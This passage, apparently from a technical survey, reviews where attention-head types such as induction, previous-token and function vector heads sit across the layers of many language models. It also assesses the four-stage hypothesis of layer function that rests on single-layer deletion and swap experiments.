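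Gemma-2-2B fits the trend less well. Three of the four induction heads the paper found, including the strongest, 15.0, are past the middle. The paper picked out heads by how far their behaviour on particular inputs departs from an average, so the list is incomplete and doesn't show where most of Gemma's induction heads are. *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?* (2025) ranked the heads of 12 models by induction score and generally found the top 2% in early-middle layers, which agrees with Olsson and colleagues' result for deep models.

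Nearly all these positions come from a single training run per model, so some of the differences may be due to chance. Xu tested this by training an eight-layer model six times with different random seeds. The model had to recall a codeword from earlier in a text. Xu identified the heads whose outputs became much more varied as the model learned the task. These heads were all in layer 0 in one run and in layers 5 to 7 in the other five.

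Ablation showed a smaller difference between runs. In one of the five later-layer runs, removing four heads in layer 0 cut accuracy from 53% to 25%, about as much as removing the heads Xu had identified in layers 6 and 7. The codewords also came from a fixed list of 512, so a head could recognise one without help from a previous-token head. Induction heads need that help, so they cannot work in layer 0, which may limit how much their depth varies. They can be stable once formed. The 124M model's induction circuit consisted of the same five heads before and after further training on a different collection of web text.

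### Previous-token heads

Previous-token heads need only token positions, so they could work in any layer, including layer 0. At least one must come before the first induction head. Xu searched for them in the same models and found that each of the three smaller models has a single head that attends to the previous token far more selectively than any other head in that model. The table lists the strongest such head in each model, along with the two from GPT-2 small's circuit.

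| Model | Layers | Previous-token head | Relative depth | Earliest named induction head |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | 12 | 2.2, 4.11 | 0.18, 0.36 | Layer 5 |
| GPT-2-style model, 124M | 12 | 6.9 | 0.55 | Layer 7 |
| Pythia 160M | 12 | 3.2 | 0.27 | Layer 5 |
| Pythia 1B | 16 | 3.5 | 0.20 | Layer 4 |
| Pythia 410M | 24 | 5.2 | 0.22 | Layer 7 |
| OLMo 1B | 16 | 11.10 | 0.73 | Layer 2 |
| OLMoE 1B-7B | 16 | 8.10 | 0.53 | Layer 5 |

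In the Pythia models, this head stays between 0.20 and 0.27 of the model's depth, a narrower range than the induction heads cover. Its layer number also changes little, from 3 to 5, so we can't tell from these three models whether the head stays at a constant fraction of the depth or at a constant layer.

Both OLMo models have previous-token heads early enough to supply their induction heads, even though the models seem to break the order that the induction circuit requires. OLMo 1B's strongest previous-token head, 11.10, is in layer 11, too late to supply two of its three induction heads, which are in layers 2 and 4. But the model also has weaker previous-token heads in layers 0 and 1, including 0.5, 0.6 and 1.2. OLMoE similarly has a strong previous-token head in layer 0, before its first induction head in layer 5. The circuit therefore doesn't necessarily use the previous-token head with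 the highest score.

Ablation confirms that previous-token heads matter for induction. Removing the eight or nine most selective ones reduced accuracy on the A B test from 4.05% to 0% in Pythia 1B, from 1% to 0% in OLMo 1B and from 4.8% to 0.3% in OLMoE. Accuracy was low even before the removal, and OLMo 1B's 1% is only 20 correct answers on 2,000 sequences. Xu removed the heads as a group, so the test doesn't show which of them feed the induction heads.

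Some previous-token attention is spread across multiple heads. *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (2026) identifies head 1.1 as the previous-token head of one language model, but also finds a pair of weight components, one for queries and one for keys, that produce the same behaviour across several heads in layer 1. A search that keeps only heads above a cutoff would find head 1.1 but miss much of the previous-token attention in the other heads.

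### A model with all its induction heads in one layer

Most of the models above have induction heads in several layers. *Through the Bottleneck* (S, Sojitra and Chauhan, 2026) reports a model in which all five detected induction heads are in layer 12. The model has 24 layers, so these heads are at a relative depth of 0.52. It has eight heads per layer and 114 million parameters. The researchers trained it on web text, code and mathematics, and then on TinyStories, a collection of simple children's stories.

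The model uses multi-head latent attention, a design that saves memory during text generation. Each layer compresses the residual stream at each position from 512 numbers into a single vector of 128. All eight heads then compute their values and the content part of their keys from this vector. Information about position enters the keys separately.

According to S and colleagues, the previous-token heads form in layers 1 to 5, where they can feed the induction heads in layer 12. However, their list of the strongest heads includes head 10.6, which gives 95% of its attention to the previous token, so previous-token heads are not confined to the first few layers. Head 10.6 is still early enough to feed layer 12.

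S and colleagues suggest that the compressed vector causes the concentration. An induction head's keys and values both depend on this vector, so they argue that sharing one layer's vector among all the induction heads is more efficient than reconstructing the same information in several layers.

This argument gives a reason for induction heads to group together, but each layer has its own compressed vector, and the design doesn't prevent induction heads from forming in other layers. Ordinary attention can produce a similar concentration. In Xu's 124M model, four of the five induction heads are in layer 8 and the fifth is in layer 7. In Olsson and colleagues' small attention-only models, the induction heads are in the last layer.

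The evidence comes from one model and one random seed. S and colleagues acknowledge that they did not train an equivalent model with ordinary attention, so they cannot attribute the concentration to the compressed vector. They also scored the heads on 50 story passages instead of repeated random tokens. The five induction heads scored only 0.19 to 0.25, compared with 0.75 to 0.94 for the three example heads in Olsson and colleagues' 40-layer model, but the two tests are not directly comparable. A test on random tokens might also find induction heads in other layers. The result does show that a single layer can stand out on this measure in one trained model. Testing whether latent attention generally has this effect would require several seeds and a matched comparison.

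*How Depth Growth and Looping Shape In-Context Learning in Language Models* (2026) found that in models that reuse or copy layers, strong induction heads recur at regular intervals through the stack.

### How the score and threshold change the location

A prefix-matching score measures only where a head attends. Olsson and colleagues found that their full-scale models with more than 16 layers contain a few heads that score well on prefix matching but negatively on copying. These heads attend to the expected next token but do not promote it, so they are not induction heads by their definition. Identifying induction heads by attention alone would include these heads, but only in the deeper models, which could falsely suggest that the position of induction heads changes as models get deeper.

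*Mechanistic Data Attribution* (2026) gives another reason to measure copying. It looked for the training examples that most help induction heads develop, and identified them less well when it represented a head by its attention pattern alone than when it also included what the head writes.

A strong attention score does not guarantee that the model can use the pattern. In Pythia 160M, Venkatesh found a head that gave 67% of its attention to the induction target, but the model predicted the repeated token worse than chance, and ablating up to 20 heads made no meaningful difference. In Xu's version of the test, by contrast, removing heads 5.0 and 8.2 reduced the model's accuracy from 4.7% to 0.05%. When performance is this weak, whether the model appears to have a working induction circuit can depend on the choice of test.

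The average depth also depends on the selectivity cutoff. In OLMo 1B, a cutoff of 50 identifies heads 2.11, 4.12 and 12.8 as induction heads, with an average relative depth of 0.40. A cutoff of 100 excludes head 12.8, and the average falls to 0.20. Ablation favours the stricter cutoff in this case, because removing only the two early heads reduced the number of correct answers from 20 to 1, and removing head 12.8 as well made no further difference.

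In Pythia 1B, a lower cutoff works better. Three heads pass a cutoff of 50, six pass 30 and eleven pass 10. Removing the first three left 0.25% accuracy, and only removing all eleven brought accuracy to zero. No single cutoff therefore captures the working circuit equally well in both models.

Using a fixed percentage of heads creates a different problem, because the number selected grows with the model. The top 2% is about 3 heads in a model with 12 layers of 12 heads, but about 20 in one with 32 layers of 32. Xu found between 3 and 11 heads above the selectivity cutoff in most of the models tested, with no steady increase as the total number of heads grew. If that holds for larger models, a percentage cutoff will include more and more weak heads, and their layers will influence the average. However, Venkatesh's ablations suggest that the circuit itself can spread across more heads. Removing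 80% of the induction ability took ablating 22 heads in Pythia 1.4B and 28 in Pythia 6.9B, compared with 2 to 6 in the Qwen2.5 models.

Labelling each head by its strongest behaviour can also hide an induction head. In Pythia 410M, head 11.14 attends mainly to the first token, so this rule would classify it as a first-token head. But it is also strongly selective for the induction target, and removing it alone cut the model's induction performance by half. Without it, the deepest named induction head would be in layer 8 instead of layer 11.

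## Literal copying, fuzzy matching and task encoding at different depths

An induction head can only repeat a token that is already in the text. But given the prompt "hot: cold, tall: short, big:", a language model can answer "small", which isn't in the prompt. The model has to infer from the examples that the task is to give opposites, an ability researchers call in-context learning. Function vector heads contribute by encoding which task the examples demonstrate. Encoding a task seems more abstract than copying a token, so one might expect these heads to sit deeper than induction heads.

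### How function vector heads work

Todd, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Function Vectors in Large Language Models*, identified these heads in three steps:

1. They ran the model on prompts with ten correct examples of a task and averaged each head's output at the last token.
2. They shuffled the answers in the examples, so that "hot" might come with "short" and the prompt no longer demonstrated a task.
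3. They ran the model on the shuffled prompt, replaced one head's output with its average from step 1, and measured how much the probability of the correct answer rose.

The score of head a on a shuffled prompt p is therefore

P(correct answer | p, with a's output replaced) − P(correct answer | p)

averaged over many prompts and tasks. The sum of the top heads' average outputs on a task is that task's function vector. For GPT-J, which has 28 layers and 448 heads, Todd and colleagues used only ten heads. Without any examples, GPT-J gave the right answer 5.5% of the time across six tasks. When the researchers added the function vector to the residual stream at layer 9, it was right 57.5% of the time. The vector for opposites also works in ordinary sentences. GPT-J normally completes "The word 'limitless', means" with "without limits", but with the vector added it writes "finite".

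The data flow limits where these heads can sit. A function vector has little effect when added in late layers, which suggests that later layers have to carry out the task and that the vector does not supply the answer itself. Function vector heads therefore need some layers after them. They probably also need some before them, because they attend mostly to the answers in the examples, and "cold" alone doesn't show that the task is opposites. An earlier layer has to bring information about "hot" to that position.

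Within these limits, Todd and colleagues found the strongest heads mainly in the early-middle and middle layers of five models. The table converts their reported layer numbers to relative depths.

| Model | Layers | What the researchers located | Layer | Relative depth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-J | 28 | Three of the top ten heads | 8, 12, 24 | 0.30, 0.44, 0.89 |
| GPT-NeoX | 44 | Cluster of top heads | 10 to 20 | 0.23 to 0.47 |
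| Llama 2 13B | 40 | Point where adding the vector loses its effect | About 20 to 25 | 0.51 to 0.64 |
| Llama 2 70B | 80 | Point where adding the vector loses its effect | About 48 | 0.61 |

The two Llama 2 models can be used to test whether the vector stops working at a fixed layer number or at a fixed fraction of the model's depth. If the layer number were the same in both models, the vector would lose its effect at layers 20 to 25 of the 80-layer model. If the fraction were the same, this would happen at about layers 41 to 51, and the observed drop falls in that range. This test shows how late the rest of the model can still use the vector, not where the heads sit. The heads' positions vary more, and Todd and colleagues point out that they cluster earlier in GPT-NeoX than in the other models.

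Which heads encode a task also depends on how the prompt presents it. *Do different prompting methods yield a common task representation in language models?* (2025) found that some heads in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct encode a task only when the prompt gives examples, some only when it gives instructions, and some in both cases.

### Induction and function vector heads in 12 models

Kayo Yin and Jacob Steinhardt compared induction heads and function vector heads in *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?* They studied 12 models with 6 to 48 layers: seven Pythia models, four GPT-2 models and Llama 2 7B. They scored function vector heads by Todd and colleagues' method, using 37 tasks with 100 prompts each. For induction heads, they used a prefix-matching score like that of Olsson and colleagues, averaged over 1,000 sequences, each made of 50 random tokens repeated once. The induction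 score therefore reflects only attention, while the function vector score measures a head's effect on the answer.

The researchers took the top 2% of each model's heads on each score as its induction heads and function vector heads. The function vector heads generally sat slightly deeper than the induction heads. The paper marks the average layers as lines on its plots but doesn't give their values, so the size of the gap is hard to compare across models. In shallow models, the averages also come from very few heads, with only one of each type in the six-layer Pythia 70M.

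Yin and Steinhardt suggest that the deeper position may mean that function vector heads perform more abstract computations, but they call this speculative. A head can also sit later because its inputs take more steps to prepare, even if its own computation is simple. The need for later layers to carry out the task can't explain the deeper position, because it would push function vector heads towards earlier layers.

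The two sets share few heads. In seven of the 12 models, no head belongs to both, and in the other five, 5% to 15% of the induction heads are also function vector heads. In a model with 1,024 heads, that would be one to three heads out of about 20. The scores are still related, since function vector heads in most models rank around the 90th to 95th percentile for induction. GPT-J shows the same partial overlap. The three heads in the table above, 8.1, 12.10 and 24.6, also score between 0.31 and 0.56 for prefix matching, while several others in the top ten score low.

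### Heads that change type during training

Training may explain part of this relationship. Yin and Steinhardt followed individual heads through eight checkpoints of the seven Pythia models. Induction heads appeared at around step 1,000 of 143,000, and function vector heads at around step 16,000. Many of the heads that became function vector heads first had high induction scores, which fell as their function vector scores rose. Yin and Steinhardt saw no change in the opposite direction.

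The average position of a head type can shift when heads change function, even though each head stays in its layer. If the deeper induction heads are the ones that tend to change function, the remaining induction heads will sit earlier on average, without any new ones forming in the earlier layers. The paper doesn't test this, but the position of a type may therefore depend on how long a model has trained as well as on how many layers it has.

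Yin and Steinhardt consider two explanations for the change. Induction heads may be an early form of function vector heads, which the model replaces once it develops the more effective mechanism. This would explain why the change goes only one way, but not why some function vector heads never had a high induction score. Alternatively, function vector heads may combine induction with something else, and their induction scores may fall as their attention becomes more varied. In that case, function vector heads with little induction behaviour should matter less, but ablating them still greatly reduced accuracy on tasks learned from examples.

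In models with more than a billion parameters, ablating induction heads while keeping the top function vector heads did about as little damage as ablating random heads. In Pythia 70M, the two types mattered about equally. A head type can keep roughly the same place in the network while its importance changes with model size, which Yin and Steinhardt take as evidence against strong claims that mechanisms are universal.

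### Copying words and copying tokens

*The Dual-Route Model of Induction* (Feucht, Todd and colleagues, 2025) found that heads that copy exact tokens do not sit below heads that copy meanings in Llama 2 7B, Llama 3 8B, OLMo 2 7B and Pythia 6.9B, so depth in these models does not simply run from literal to abstract.

They distinguished heads that copy a single token from heads that copy a whole word. The word "waxwing", for example, may consist of three tokens: "w", "ax" and "wing". To find heads that copy the word as a unit, which they call concept induction heads, they proceeded as follows:

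1. They built a prompt from random tokens followed by "waxwing", then the same random tokens again, then "w".
2. They made a second prompt with different tokens in the first half, leaving nothing to copy.
3. They took a head's output at the last random token before the final "w" in the first prompt and inserted it at the same position in the second.
4. They measured how much this raised the probability of "ax" after "w".

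A head that passes this test raises the probability of a token two places ahead, so it probably carries information about the whole word. To find token-copying heads, the researchers replaced the word with random tokens and measured the probability of the next token.

Among the top 16 heads of each kind, concept-copying heads were concentrated in early-middle layers, while token-copying heads were more scattered and more likely to appear in late layers. Few heads scored high on both token copying and concept copying, although some did both to some degree. For example, head 11.2 of Llama 2 7B, at a relative depth of 0.35, was the third-strongest token copier but also attended to the ends of words.

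Part of this pattern comes from the test for concept copying, which inserted the head's output at the token before "w" but measured the prediction at "w". A later attention layer has to carry the information from one position to the next, so a head in the last layer cannot score on concept copying. Token copying doesn't need this step, so a head in any layer can score on it. This helps explain why concept-copying heads are rarely found in late layers, but it doesn't explain why token-copying heads often are.

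The late token-copying heads also seem to conflict with Yin and Steinhardt's finding that induction heads are generally in early-middle layers. Both studies include Pythia 6.9B and Llama 2 7B, so the choice of models can't fully explain the difference. It may come from how the heads were scored. Yin and Steinhardt ranked induction heads by where they attend, while Feucht and colleagues ranked token copiers by their effect on the prediction. In Llama 2 7B, the correlation between attending to the next token and promoting it was 0.63, so the two rankings could pick different heads.

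Ablation suggests that the two kinds of copying run in parallel. In Llama 2 7B, removing the concept-copying heads damaged translation, synonyms and antonyms but not the copying of nonsense. Removing the token-copying heads damaged the copying of nonsense but not the other three tasks. The model could still copy English words after either ablation, since either kind of head can do it. With 32 token-copying heads ablated, Llama 3 8B rewrote a short Python loop as an equivalent one-line expression when asked to copy it. The separation was less clear in Pythia 6.9B.

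Meaning-based copying can therefore begin before literal copying has finished. But all four models have 32 layers, so the study can't show whether either kind of head would have the same position in a deeper model.

### A head that matches rhymes

In Anthropic's Claude Haiku 3.5, the order looks closer to the expected one. *HeadVis* (Luger, Kamath and colleagues, 2026) used an interactive tool to inspect the model's attention heads on a broad range of text and found induction heads across all layers. Those in early layers often copied literally, while those in middle layers matched more loosely. Some of the looser heads matched opposites, family relations such as "aunt" and "uncle", or words across languages.

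One of these heads matched rhymes in a poem. At the word "gleam", which had not appeared before, it attended to the line break after "dream". The researchers broke its behaviour down into features, which are directions in the residual stream that represent recognisable properties. The query at "gleam" contained a feature for an "ea" sound at the end of a line, which matched a feature in the key at the line break for a line break after an "ee" sound. The head then copied the line break into the prediction.

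Only the matching was fuzzy, since once the head had attended to the line break, it copied the line break just as a literal induction head would. This may explain the difference in depth. The embedding already identifies each token, so a literal head needs only a record of the preceding token, which one earlier layer can provide. The rhyme head needs a record of the preceding sound, and "gleam" is two tokens, so earlier layers have to combine them before its sound is available.

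That requirement limits how early fuzzy matching can happen, but not how late literal copying can, so it is compatible with the late token-copying heads that Feucht and colleagues found. It also suggests a problem with surveys that use repeated random tokens. Luger and colleagues note that the standard induction score does not track fuzzy induction, because it counts only exact matches. If fuzzy induction heads tend to sit deeper, those surveys will place induction too early on average.

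Two other heads in Haiku 3.5 had more than one function, and their original labels did not describe most of what they did. An early-layer head known for tracking the width of a line, by attending from one line break to the previous one, also linked the pieces of long words and the two tokens of a year such as 1776. Its internal activity formed a separate cluster for each of the three behaviours. A middle-layer head known for answering multiple-choice questions had the broader function of finding whatever content the model was about to mention again.

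### A census of Mistral-7B

Oskin (2026), in *Retrofitting Unbounded Context onto Stock Language Models*, measured how common such mixtures are across all 1,024 heads of Mistral-7B, a 32-layer model, using 100 passages of 2,048 tokens from four novels. Oskin sorted each head's attention into 12 operations, mainly by the position of the attended token. The count excluded attention sinks, which received 60% of all attention. These are tokens that absorb attention when a head has nothing useful to read. The table groups the operations and adds distant function words and punctuation, which Oskin counted separately. It also shows how much the larger shares varied between groups of layers.

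| Where attention goes | Share of the rest | Range across layer groups |
|---|---|---|
| The current token and the 64 before it | 52.5% | 48% to 57% |
| Content words at least 65 tokens back | 18.4% | 18% to 19% |
| Function words and punctuation at least 65 tokens back | 17.3% | 13% to 22% |
| Induction targets and earlier copies of the current token | 5.9% | – |
| Sentence starts, numbers, formatting, quotes and brackets | 5.8% | – |

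The mix barely changes with depth. Early layers do not specialise in nearby tokens, and later layers do not specialise in distant ones.

Individual heads also mix operations. Oskin classed one head as nearly pure, 18 as mixed and 1,005 as diffuse. For the median head, the most common operation accounted for only 23% of its attention outside the sinks. The previous token was the top target for 214 heads, but calling them all previous-token heads would ignore most of what many of them do. Random-token tests can hide this mixing because they remove the grammar and meaning that a head might respond to in ordinary prose.

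The census may overstate how much heads mix operations. It counts attention but not how much information each attended token contributes, whereas Feucht and colleagues weighted attention by the size of the value vector. A head could divide its attention widely and still affect the prediction mainly through one operation. The amount of mixing also depends on how the operations are grouped. When Oskin merged the 12 operations into four families, 191 heads read nearby text almost exclusively. Oskin also did not ablate any heads in the census, so it describes their behaviour without showing whether the model's performance depends on them.

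A narrower test did find a group of heads with a clear location. Oskin looked for heads that read distant text and tested a rule that finds the earlier occurrence of the current token that these heads attend to, then predicts the token that followed it. Oskin selected sixteen heads separately on each half of the novels, and thirteen appeared in both selections, all in layers 15 to 22 (relative depths of 0.48 to 0.71). The rule raised agreement with the model's top prediction by about 1.6 percentage points when added to a baseline that used only the words of the text, compared with 0.6 to 0.7 points for always using the latest earlier occurrence.

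These heads match both literally and by context, so they don't fit at a single point on a scale from literal to abstract. All 13 attend more strongly to a repeated sequence of two tokens than to a single repeated token, as one would expect of induction. But they can also use content to choose between occurrences. After "to pay the", they attended to "coach" because "to tell the coach" had appeared in the same scene. The literal match was only the word "the", which occurs throughout a novel, so something else must have guided the choice.

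The location of distant readers also depends on how narrowly one defines them. If the type includes every head whose top target is distant content, there are 490, with some in every layer. Layers 15 to 22, a quarter of the model, contain 145 of them, or 30%, only slightly more than the 25% expected from an even spread.

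## The four-stage hypothesis and its single-layer deletions and swaps

Heads of one type can sit at different depths in different models, but the layers as a whole might still go through the same phases in every model. Researchers first made this kind of claim about BERT, which Google released in 2018. BERT reads a whole sentence at once and learns by filling in hidden words rather than by predicting the next token.

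### Earlier claims about BERT

Tenney, Das and Pavlick (2019), in *BERT Rediscovers the Classical NLP Pipeline*, compared BERT's layers with the steps of older language software. Such software labels each word's part of speech, then analyses the grammar, then works out who did what to whom, and finally links expressions that refer to the same thing. The researchers left BERT unchanged and trained probes, which are small classifiers that read one kind of information from a model's vectors. Each probe could combine all the layers, using learned weights s(0) to s(L) that add up to 1. The weighted average

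Σ ℓ × s(ℓ)

then gives the typical layer ℓ for that kind of information. On this measure, the information appeared in roughly the order of the older software.

The order was generally the same in the 12-layer and 24-layer versions of BERT, and each kind of information appeared at about the same relative depth in both. Tenney and colleagues call this a stretching effect. This amounts to the constant-fraction claim applied to information instead of heads.

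The layers they found depended on the method, though. When the researchers gave a probe access to one more layer at a time, most of the improvement came in layers 1 to 7 of the 24-layer model. Probes that could use every layer put the most weight on layers 9 to 20. Tenney and colleagues suggest that shallow cues are enough for most examples, while the hard ones need later layers. The order held only on average. In "he smoked Toronto in the playoffs", the probes first labelled "Toronto" as a city, then as the thing being smoked, and then as an organisation, the sports team.

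*What's so special about BERT's layers?* (2020) found a similar order in a Dutch BERT and a multilingual one, but the information for a task was spread over many layers. Niu, Lu and Penn (2022), in *Does BERT Rediscover a Classical NLP Pipeline?*, re-examined the original evidence and concluded that the separation into layers "lacks conclusive empirical support". They used a probe that also accounted for token position, training round and random seed, and found stronger regularities than those tied to depth.

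The idea of an opening stage in models that predict the next token comes from *Softmax Linear Units* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022). The paper describes neurons in early layers that respond to words or phrases made of several tokens. It calls this process detokenization, and Lad and colleagues adopted the term for the first of their four stages.

### Deleting and swapping every layer

Lad and colleagues ran their interventions on 16 models from five families.

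| Family | Models | Layers |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | small, medium, large, XL | 12, 24, 36, 48 |
| Pythia | 410M, 1.4B, 2.8B, 6.9B | 24, 24, 32, 32 |
| Phi | 1, 1.5, 2 | 24, 24, 32 |
| Llama 3.2 | 1B, 3B | 16, 28 |
| Qwen2.5 | 0.5B, 1.5B, 3B | 24, 28, 36 |

The researchers deleted one layer at a time from each model, then separately swapped each pair of neighbouring layers. GPT-2 XL, for example, needed 48 deletions and 47 swaps. After each change, and without any retraining, they ran the model on a million tokens from the Pile, a large collection of mostly English text, and compared its predictions with those of the intact model.

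The NeurIPS 2025 version of the paper, *Remarkable Robustness of LLMs*, reports that the models kept 72% to 95% of their original top-1 accuracy (how often the most probable token is correct) after deletions and swaps. That range cannot describe the first layer, where both interventions were catastrophic. Interventions in the middle layers did little damage, while the damage at the last layer varied by model. Accuracy on three benchmarks (HellaSwag, ARC-Easy and LAMBADA) followed a similar pattern, generally collapsing after an intervention at either end of the stack.

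Swaps usually did less damage than deletions, as we would expect from the data flow. Deleting a layer removes its output from the input of every later layer. Swapping it with the next layer removes that output only from the next layer's input, and all the layers above the pair still receive both layers' outputs.

The indirect-object circuit in GPT-2 small shows how a model can depend on the order of its head types and still tolerate every swap of adjacent layers in the middle of the stack. If layers 4 and 5 trade places, the induction heads in layer 5 can no longer read the output of previous-token head 4.11, but they can still read that of 2.2, and induction head 6.9 can read both. If layers 8 and 9 trade places, name movers 9.6 and 9.9 lose the signal from S-inhibition heads 8.6 and 8.10 but still receive it from 7.3 and 7.9. The circuit has several heads of most types, spread over neighbouring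 layers, so a swap should weaken it without breaking it.

Lad and colleagues proposed four stages based on these results and on measurements of attention, neurons and intermediate predictions. The positions in the table are approximate because the stages overlap.

| Stage | Proposed function | Approximate position |
|---|---|---|
| Detokenization | Combine neighbouring tokens into words and phrases | First few layers |
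| Feature engineering | Build up information about entities, context and the task | Up to about the middle |
| Prediction ensembling | Turn that information into candidate next tokens | From about the middle, with prediction neurons peaking near 0.85 |
| Residual sharpening | Suppress features and tokens that no longer fit | Last few layers |

### Detokenization

A tokeniser often splits a word into pieces that mean little separately, such as the "w", "ax" and "wing" of "waxwing". Lad and colleagues propose that the first layers put these pieces together. Two observations support this. Heads in early layers give more of their attention to the nearest tokens than heads in later layers do. The early layers also contain subjoiner heads, which attend from a later piece of a word to its earlier pieces. The Haiku 3.5 head that links the pieces of long words and the two tokens of a year does the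 same kind of work and is also in an early layer.

Oskin's census of Mistral-7B found almost the same mix of near and distant attention at every depth. This seems to conflict with the observation about nearby tokens, but Oskin counted the current token and the 64 before it as one group. The results would therefore not show any shift in attention from the last few tokens to the last few dozen as depth increases.

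Attention to nearby tokens has uses besides joining the pieces of a word. The previous-token heads whose output induction heads use also sit early in GPT-2 small and the Pythia models, and they work just as well when every word is a single token. Such heads could account for much of the local attention in early layers.

The damage at the first layer is separate evidence, and it has several possible explanations. Every later layer was trained on a residual stream that already contained the first layer's output. Without that output, the second layer receives bare embeddings, which it never received in training. The first layer may in effect complete the embedding, in which case the model would fail even on text in which every word is one token. Early layers may also produce the massive activations on which later attention depends. If the cause is lost detokenization, the damage should be greatest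 at the ends of multi-token words, but a divergence averaged over a million tokens cannot show this.

### Feature engineering

After the first few layers, deletions and swaps do much less damage. Lad and colleagues propose that at this depth the model gradually builds a representation of what the text is about, without yet predicting a specific next token.

Their main test used the Word-in-Context dataset, where the task is to decide whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences. For example, "bank" has different meanings in "river bank" and "savings bank". The researchers tried to answer from the model's vectors at each layer. In all five families, accuracy rose gradually, peaked around the middle of the model and then fell. The effect is small, since accuracy stayed between roughly 52% and 64% and guessing gives 50%. Still, the peak came at a similar relative depth in models of different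 sizes, much as one would expect from the stretching effect.

The other half of the argument comes from the logit lens, which Lad and colleagues applied after every layer. They computed the entropy of the resulting distribution, which measures how widely the probability is spread. If GPT-2 gave all 50,257 vocabulary tokens the same probability, the entropy would be 15.6 bits. In the first part of the model, the entropy stays high while Word-in-Context accuracy rises, so the model appears to gather information before turning any of it into a prediction.

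High entropy can also mean that the lens fails to decode the layer, a problem Belrose and colleagues found in several models. The entropy curves therefore show when a prediction becomes decodable by the lens, though it may exist in another form several layers earlier.

The swaps provide more direct evidence that neighbouring layers do similar work here. In Pythia 1.4B and GPT-2 XL, Lad and colleagues recorded what each layer wrote into the stream before and after a swap. They compared the outputs by cosine similarity, which is 1 for vectors that point the same way and 0 for vectors at right angles. They calculated three values:

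- **Self-similarity** compares a moved layer's output with what the same layer writes in its usual place.
- **Index similarity** compares it with what the layer that normally occupies that place writes.
- **Adjacent similarity** compares neighbouring layers in the intact model.

In the feature-engineering region, index similarity was the highest of the three for MLPs. When an MLP ran one step early, its output was closer to its neighbour's usual output than to its own usual output. This suggests that an MLP's output depends partly on what the stream still lacks, as iterative inference predicts. The overlap was stronger in Pythia 1.4B than in GPT-2 XL, which has a similar number of parameters but twice as many layers. Lad and colleagues suggest that Pythia may have to fit the same refinement into fewer steps.

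About halfway through both models, index similarity fell sharply. From that point on, a moved MLP produced much the same output as before, and this output was nearly orthogonal to its neighbours' outputs. Lad and colleagues take this point as the boundary between feature engineering and prediction ensembling.

The function vector experiments give some independent support for a change near the middle. In both Llama 2 models, adding a task vector stopped working at or shortly after that point, which makes sense if later layers mainly turn features into predictions. The evidence includes an 80-layer model, much deeper than any that Lad and colleagues tested.

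The attention heads changed differently in the two models. In the second half of Pythia 1.4B, the outputs of neighbouring attention sublayers became closer to orthogonal, and the sublayers became more sensitive to being moved. In GPT-2 XL, neighbouring sublayers became more alike. Lad and colleagues suggest that GPT-2 XL has room for redundant heads because it has more layers, but the two models also differ in their training data and use of dropout. The clearest boundary between the stages therefore comes from the MLPs, and it does not imply that head types change at the same point.

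### Prediction ensembling

The next stage rests mostly on a classification of MLP neurons. Each neuron has an output vector w, which it adds to the residual stream in proportion to how strongly it fires. Multiplying this vector by the unembedding matrix U gives

U × w

which lists the neuron's direct effect on the logit of every token in the vocabulary. For most neurons, these effects are small and fairly evenly spread. A prediction neuron has a distribution with a long positive tail, so it strongly raises a small set of related tokens. A suppression neuron has a long negative tail and strongly lowers such a set. Among the neurons that Lad and colleagues examined closely in GPT-2 XL, some raise words that end in "-ing" and others lower them.

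Prediction neurons become more common in the second half of the model and peak at roughly 85% of its depth. The KL divergence between the logit lens prediction and the final output falls fastest over the same layers. Lad and colleagues conclude that many neurons contribute to the next-token prediction at once, as in a voting ensemble.

They tested this in GPT-2 XL with the 36 prediction and suppression neurons that most clearly separate "-ing" tokens from others. They trained linear probes to tell from the neurons' activity whether the next token would end in "-ing". Probes that used several neurons did better than those that used one, and some did better than the model's own predictions.

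This shows that the neurons carry partly different information. It is weaker evidence that the model combines them in the same way, because the probe learned its own weights and answered only one yes-or-no question, while the model has to choose among all tokens. The best single neurons were suppression neurons, and some of them did about as well as the model itself. A neuron that fires when "-ing" would be wrong is as informative as one that fires when it would be right. Suppression neurons may therefore help form a prediction as well as refine it afterward, which makes this stage harder to separate from the next.

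Comparisons between models give mixed support. Phi-1 has fewer prediction neurons than the later Phi models, and its predictions approach the final output more slowly. In the best-performing Phi models, nearly 15% of a layer's neurons are prediction neurons and 25% are suppression neurons. These densities are 5 to 8 times those of GPT-2 and 3 to 7 times those of Pythia. By these ratios, GPT-2 probably has no more such neurons than Pythia, yet its divergence falls more steeply and smoothly. So the number of prediction neurons cannot alone determine how fast a prediction forms. The classification also uses only weights, so a neuron that rarely fires counts as much as one that fires constantly.

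The peak in prediction neurons near 0.85 of a model's depth corresponds to about layer 9 in the 12-layer GPT-2 small and about layer 40 in the 48-layer GPT-2 XL. If both models peak near that fraction, prediction neurons keep their relative depth much better than induction heads, most of which are in the second-to-last layer of small models but in the first half of large ones. Functions that serve the output may be more closely tied to the last layers than matching earlier tokens is.

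### Residual sharpening

In roughly the last 10% of the layers, prediction neurons become less common and suppression neurons increase sharply. The logit lens prediction still keeps approaching the final output, sometimes faster than before. Lad and colleagues conclude that a different process takes over, in which the model removes features that are no longer useful and lowers the probability of tokens that don't fit. In all 16 models, MLP outputs also grow towards the end, so the last layers make large changes to the residual stream.

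The researchers also took blocks of five consecutive layers and ran each layer twice in a row, so that a block starting at layer 20 would run as 20-20-21-21-22-22 and so on. Repeating a block in the second half of the model lowered the entropy of the final distribution relative to the intact model, but repeating one near the start did not. Benchmark accuracy also improved when the block began at 80% to 90% of the depth, as with the Qwen2.5 models on HellaSwag, a test of choosing sensible endings for short passages.

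This experiment shows that late layers make the prediction more confident, but it does not isolate suppression. Repeating layers also applies their prediction neurons twice, and raising a likely token sharpens the distribution just as lowering unlikely ones does. Blocks of five layers are also too long to separate the stages in shallow models such as GPT-2 small, which has 12 layers.

Suppression can flatten a distribution as well as sharpen it. Suppose three tokens have probabilities of 0.8, 0.1 and 0.1, which gives an entropy of 0.92 bits. Ruling out one of the unlikely tokens lowers the entropy to 0.50 bits, while halving the weight of the likely token raises it to 1.25 bits. Copy suppression acts on tokens that the model currently favours, so it can raise the entropy too.

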